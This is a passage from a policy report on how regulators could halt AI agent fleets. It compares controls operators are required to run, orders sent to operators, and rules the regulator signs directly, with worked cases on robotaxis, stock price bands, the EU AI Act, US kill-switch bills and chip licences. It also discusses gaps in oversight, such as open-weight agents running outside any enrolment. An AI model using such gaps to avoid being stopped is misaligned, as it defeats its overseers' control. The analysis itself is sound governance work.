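| Arrangement | What the regulator does | What the operator does | Working case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required controls | Sets standards for the operator's controls and inspects them | Writes its own rules and decides when to use them | Checks on orders by US stockbrokers |
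| Orders to the operator | Issues an order with a deadline | Turns the order into policy and sends it out | Emergency directions to driverless cars in California |
| Directly signed rules | Signs rules that enforcers accept | Installs the regulator's public key and keeps the enforcers running | None in full, though US price bands for shares come close |

Rules that the regulator signs directly take effect fastest. If the regulator signs a refusal and the example fleet polls once a minute, the agents make about 30,000 more calls under the old rules. If the regulator instead issues an order that the operator has two minutes to turn into policy, the agents make about 150,000. Required controls can be just as fast, but only if the operator notices the problem and wants to stop.

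Accountability is clearest under required controls, because the operator wrote the rules and chose when to apply them. With an order, the regulator is responsible for its content and the operator for carrying it out. The regulator and the operator can each blame the other if a directly signed rule stops a transfer halfway.

Direct signing also leaves the most room for abuse, because an enforcer that accepts the regulator's signature applies the rule before anyone at the operator has read it. If the regulator sends a bad order to the operator instead, the operator can question it, ask a court to block it or at least tell its customers.

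### Emergency directions to driverless cars

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) has allowed police officers, dispatchers and other emergency officials to send a company with a fleet of driverless cars an "emergency geofencing message" naming an area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid that area.

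In the six stages of revocation described earlier, the company meets the deadline once it has sent the direction, even if cars are still on the street. The law does not require each car to confirm. Other duties partly fill this gap. The company must monitor every car continuously and answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car.

Officials can send messages by any common means of communication and identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates. That makes the system easy to use at a fire, but the company has to interpret the message and decide whether it is genuine within the same two minutes. After officials give notice that they want to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. That would be a good time to agree on how senders will prove their identity.

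Every message must include a duration, which the official can extend. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first drafted rules that commenters considered broader than the law. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV then changed its definition of an avoidance area to follow the duration the official sets.

The DMV can punish companies that ignore a message. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the DMV's warning that violations may lead to a permit being restricted or suspended. The department can also limit a fleet's size, locations, speed and the weather it may operate in, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

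The department used a restriction of this kind against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that an order barring Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways took effect on 11 November. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

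The DMV changed Waymo's permit and left Waymo to change its cars' behavior. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. That was probably sensible if the cars elsewhere run similar software. If the DMV had instead signed a rule for the cars itself, the rule could not properly have applied in Phoenix, and the department would have had to define "freeway" in terms of Waymo's maps.

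### An order that the company could not apply precisely

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

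The order went too far in practice because it depended on knowing people's nationality. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as having "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A signed rule would have had the same problem, because an enforcer that received "refuse foreign nationals" without knowing anyone's nationality could only refuse everyone or ignore the rule.

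The department ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. For those 18 days, a company whose agents ran on either model had to switch to another or stop. The example operator should therefore have a second model, preferably from another supplier, already tested with its policy.

### Price bands and checks on trades

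Under a plan called limit up-limit down, US stock markets use a central rule that changes throughout the day and that every trading venue enforces for itself. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, introduced the plan, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

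Central data processors collect trades from all the venues. For each share, they calculate a reference price R, usually the average price over the previous five minutes, and publish two limits:

lower band = R × (1 − p), upper band = R × (1 + p).

For most of the day, p is 5% for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above that price. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, the bands are $95 and $105. Each venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. The processors publish new bands only when the reference price has moved by at least 1%, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds.

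If the lowest asking price falls to $95, trading can continue at that price for 15 seconds. If the market has not recovered by then, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies at every venue.

Venues can check orders very quickly because they already have the bands to compare them with. The processors have almost no discretion because they apply a formula that the SEC approved in advance, so an official who dislikes a company cannot use the bands to stop its shares from trading. A regulator that wants to send rules directly to agents could do the same by setting the formula publicly and sending only the numbers through the channel.

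A fixed formula can still work badly in unusual conditions. On 24 August 2015, after prices fell steeply at the market's opening, the bands led to 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The pauses made some of the funds harder to value, and the exchanges later changed the plan.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, also requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's software must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer with a fast trading program cannot switch them off. The broker chooses the limits, reviews the system regularly, and has its chief executive certify it every year.

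In August 2012, required controls failed at Knight Capital, a large broker. Its staff installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which sent orders repeatedly because it did not detect that they had already been filled. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million. When engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, the old code started running there too.

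The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight suffered its loss. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls in 2013, but this was 14 months after the loss. A regulator of AI agents could ask for evidence that controls work before a loss occurs, such as a monthly test in which every enforcer must refuse a forbidden call that would do no harm if it went through.

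### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act relies on required controls and orders to companies. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Most of the example fleet's record-keeping would probably fall outside this category. If 100 of the agents screened job applicants, the duties would apply to those 100.

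| Duty or power | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The system's provider, in its design | People must be able to override the system and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure |
| Monitoring | The organisation using the system | It must assign trained people to oversight and suspend use if it finds a serious risk |
| Corrective action | The provider | It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
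| Orders | National authorities | They can require correction, withdrawal or recall within a period of at most 15 working days |

The Act sets no time limit for a stop button to take effect. An operator could comply with a button that halts new tasks but lets queued jobs run, unless a technical standard or a regulator rules this out. The period of fifteen working days is usually three weeks, long enough for one example agent to make about 907,000 calls. That period suits a faulty hiring model better than an agent deleting records, although the provider's own duty to act is immediate.

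These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which most agents run on, started in August 2026 and allow it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

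None of this gives a European authority a channel to the enforcers. The authority can order a provider to disable a system, but the provider has to find every copy and turn it off.

### What the US bills would let the government stop

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger government powers over the developers of the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

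The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

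A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order to use it.

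These measures need different kinds of machinery:

| Measure | Bill | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse approval before release | MONITOR | An order to the company |
| Block a dangerous model | FRONTIER, SAFE | An order, if the company has not released the model |
| Halt a model already in use | SAFE, Kill Switch | An order, plus the company's own means of stopping the model |
| Limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development | SAFE | An order, plus records or measurements to check compliance |
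| Keep people in charge of AI research | SAFE | An order, plus enforcers on the company's research agents |

None of these measures requires the government to have its own technical channel. The last measure is closest to the design for fleets, because a company could comply by adding a rule that requires a person to approve any agent's request to start a large training run. Government evaluators inside the company could then read the enforcers' receipts and try forbidden calls themselves.

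The bills regulate companies that develop models, so they would affect the example operator mainly through its supplier. Their threshold for an emergency may also be far above any harm the fleet could cause. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which the sponsor has since revised, defined catastrophic risk as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Deleting a customer database would not normally meet that definition.

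Hashim and colleagues think time is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

### Agent identifiers and shared infrastructure

A regulator that wants to stop a particular agent first has to identify it and find out who runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. The identifier would link to information about the system, such as its certifications and past incidents. A bank or online shop could refuse to deal with an agent that lacked one.

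An identifier helps a regulator stop an agent only if services check it against a list of revoked agents. A regulator could publish that list and require payment services to refuse the agents on it, without contacting the agents' operators. Each service would need a recent copy of the list. A thief could reuse an identifier unless it was tied to a secret key. An operator could also start a new copy of a revoked agent under a new identifier, so a revocation sometimes has to cover all of that operator's agents.

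*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents. These systems include ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, separate channels for agents' traffic, and ways to reverse agents' actions. With a separate channel, a stock exchange could stop accepting orders from agents for ten minutes while people continued trading. This would work even if some operators ignored an instruction to pause their agents.

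This seems a better starting point for regulation than a government key in every enforcer, because it puts the check at services already subject to the law. But the benefits depend on how many services take part. If half of all payment services accept agents without identifiers, a banned agent can use those. Identifiers could also be used to track people. A credential stating each user's nationality might have let Anthropic apply the June order precisely, but hundreds of millions of people would have had to prove their nationality to use the models.

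### Chips that accept signed rules

Some researchers would put the enforcer in the processors that run AI models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposes security features that would let a chip prove facts about itself and stop working if it lacked an up-to-date licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor that sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and checks computations against rules. Authorised parties could update the rules after the chip is sold.

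Under this kind of licence, the regulator signs permission for the chip to run for 30 days or for a set number of calculations. The chip slows down or stops if the owner does not renew the licence.

Chips are a poor place to enforce most rules about agents, because a processor performs arithmetic and has no direct information about what a tool call will do. The calculations behind a database update look much the same whether it changes 12 rows or 12,000. One chip may also serve several customers at once, so stopping it to halt one fleet could halt others. Chip-level controls could more plausibly limit how many processors work together on a training run, or stop a whole data centre.

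Only new chips would have the necessary hardware, so this approach would take years to cover most computing. Manufacturers may also resist. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that its products should have no kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could use them too. This is a serious objection to a remote command that works on every chip, but a weaker one to a licence that the owner installs. Even then, whoever controls licence renewals could stop the chips by refusing to sign them.

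### One key for many fleets

A regulator's key for agents carries the same danger. Suppose 10,000 operators each ran a fleet like the example. A single mistaken order to refuse all tool calls would stop 20 million agents and, if it lasted ten minutes, block 6 billion calls. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages happened when trusted companies updated their own systems, so the danger exists even if no one steals the key or acts in bad faith.

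A regulator could reduce the damage by sending only refusals and testing each one on a few agents first, as the operator does on its own fast channel. It could also use a separate key for each sector and require signatures from several offices for any refusal that covers more than one tool or more than 100 operators.

Even with these limits, someone who stole the regulator's signing key could stop a whole sector's payments. Sending orders to the operators avoids this because each operator checks an order before applying it. If the regulator and the operators agree on a standard form and test the matching policies in advance, one employee could apply an order in under two minutes. Direct signing is worth its extra risk only where that delay matters, as it can in a stock market.

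### Political misuse and due process

A government could use a stop order to punish a company it dislikes. The June directive raised this suspicion because it applied to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, so outsiders could not judge whether the suspicion was justified. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence.

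Governments can also apply pressure without a formal order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes how OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to selected partners at the government's request, then released it widely once the administration approved. Refusing to build a technical channel would not have prevented either event. A public law with narrow powers might be safer than secret letters. Just Security suggests that one-off private directives may be the government's only option without broader safety rules.

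Several safeguards would make misuse harder. A regulator could write orders that target actions and risks rather than named companies, and publish each order in a transparency log, after a short delay if secrecy is essential. A judge or a separate agency could hold one of the required keys. These measures protect against a single dishonest official, but much less well against a government that controls all the keyholders.

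Companies also want a chance to respond before they have to stop. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the June letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but a company does need details of a fault to fix it.

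US constitutional law may require some of this process. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, classifies restrictions on releasing open models or on accessing a model over the internet as administrative prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before it occurs. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that such a ban may last only briefly before a court reviews it. An order to stop agents from writing to a database would raise this issue much less than an order to withdraw a model.

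A full hearing before every order would take too long. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had up to 72 hours just to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The example fleet makes 259 million calls in that time. It is better to let an order take effect at once but expire after, say, three days unless an independent reviewer extends it. The regulator would have to give its reasons with the order, and the company could ask a court to end it sooner.

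The operator's own urgent refusals should not expire in this way. When a regulator's order expires, the operator can keep the refusal in its own policy, so the expiry does not have to restore a dangerous permission.

### Agents outside any enrolment

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and use it to run an agent on a private machine without an enforcer. Signed rules don't reach that agent, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. People who intend harm have the strongest reason to run agents this way, so a system that covers 95% of agents could still miss most of the dangerous ones.

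Required controls are still worthwhile because accidents also happen in ordinary companies. Knight Capital, for example, was a regulated broker that lost money by accident. A bank can still refuse payments from agents that avoid enrolment, just as the example database refuses writes without a pass. Cloud providers can shut down a rented machine when ordered to.

These checks fail when an agent uses a person's own password and browser, because the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the person. Limits that apply to everyone, such as a maximum payment or a delay before the first transfer to a new account, still work.

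### When two regulators' rules conflict

An agent in one country can change a record in another, so several regulators may have a claim to govern the same call. The same problem could arise within the United States, because none of the three bills in Transformer's comparison would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

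Many conflicts are easy to resolve. If one state lets agents make payments of up to $10,000 and another sets a limit of $5,000, the operator can satisfy both by using the lower limit. This happens automatically if refusals override permissions, the same rule used for bundles from several publishers.

The method fails when one regulator requires an action that another forbids. Suppose the example operator serves customers in countries A and B. The financial regulator in A requires it to send the full record of any customer suspected of fraud within one hour. The privacy regulator in B forbids agents from sending residents' records abroad. If the agents flag 500 accounts a day and 40 belong to residents of B, the agents cannot follow both rules for those 40.

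| Customer | Rule in A | Rule in B | Result if refusals win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 residents of A | Send the record | None | The agent sends it, and the operator complies with both |
| 40 residents of B | Send the record | Do not send it | The enforcer refuses, and the operator breaks A's rule after an hour |

If O is the set of calls that some regulator requires and F the set that some regulator forbids, the conflicts are

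O ∩ F.

The operator can find most of them before the rules take effect by replaying recorded calls and looking for any that belong to both sets. Here, the replay would reveal about 40 a day.

It should then look for an action that satisfies both regulators. The agents could freeze the account immediately, which neither rule forbids, and send A a report with the time and amount of each suspicious payment but no personal details. The operator would need A's agreement to accept this in place of the full record. Until A answers, the enforcer should send these calls to a lawyer for a decision. At ten minutes each, 40 calls a day would take almost seven hours, so this can only be temporary.

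If the regulators will not compromise, the company must either choose which rule to break or stop serving the customers whose accounts create the conflict. A named executive should make that decision, and the authority should write it into the policy so that 2,000 agents do not each choose for themselves.

Regulators leave room for this process when they send orders to the operator. If both regulators signed rules directly, the enforcers would block the 40 reports every day, perhaps before anyone at the company noticed the conflict, and the operator could not substitute the shorter report without A's signature. Signing A's rule directly would not enforce it anyway, because an enforcer can block a tool call but cannot make an agent send a report.
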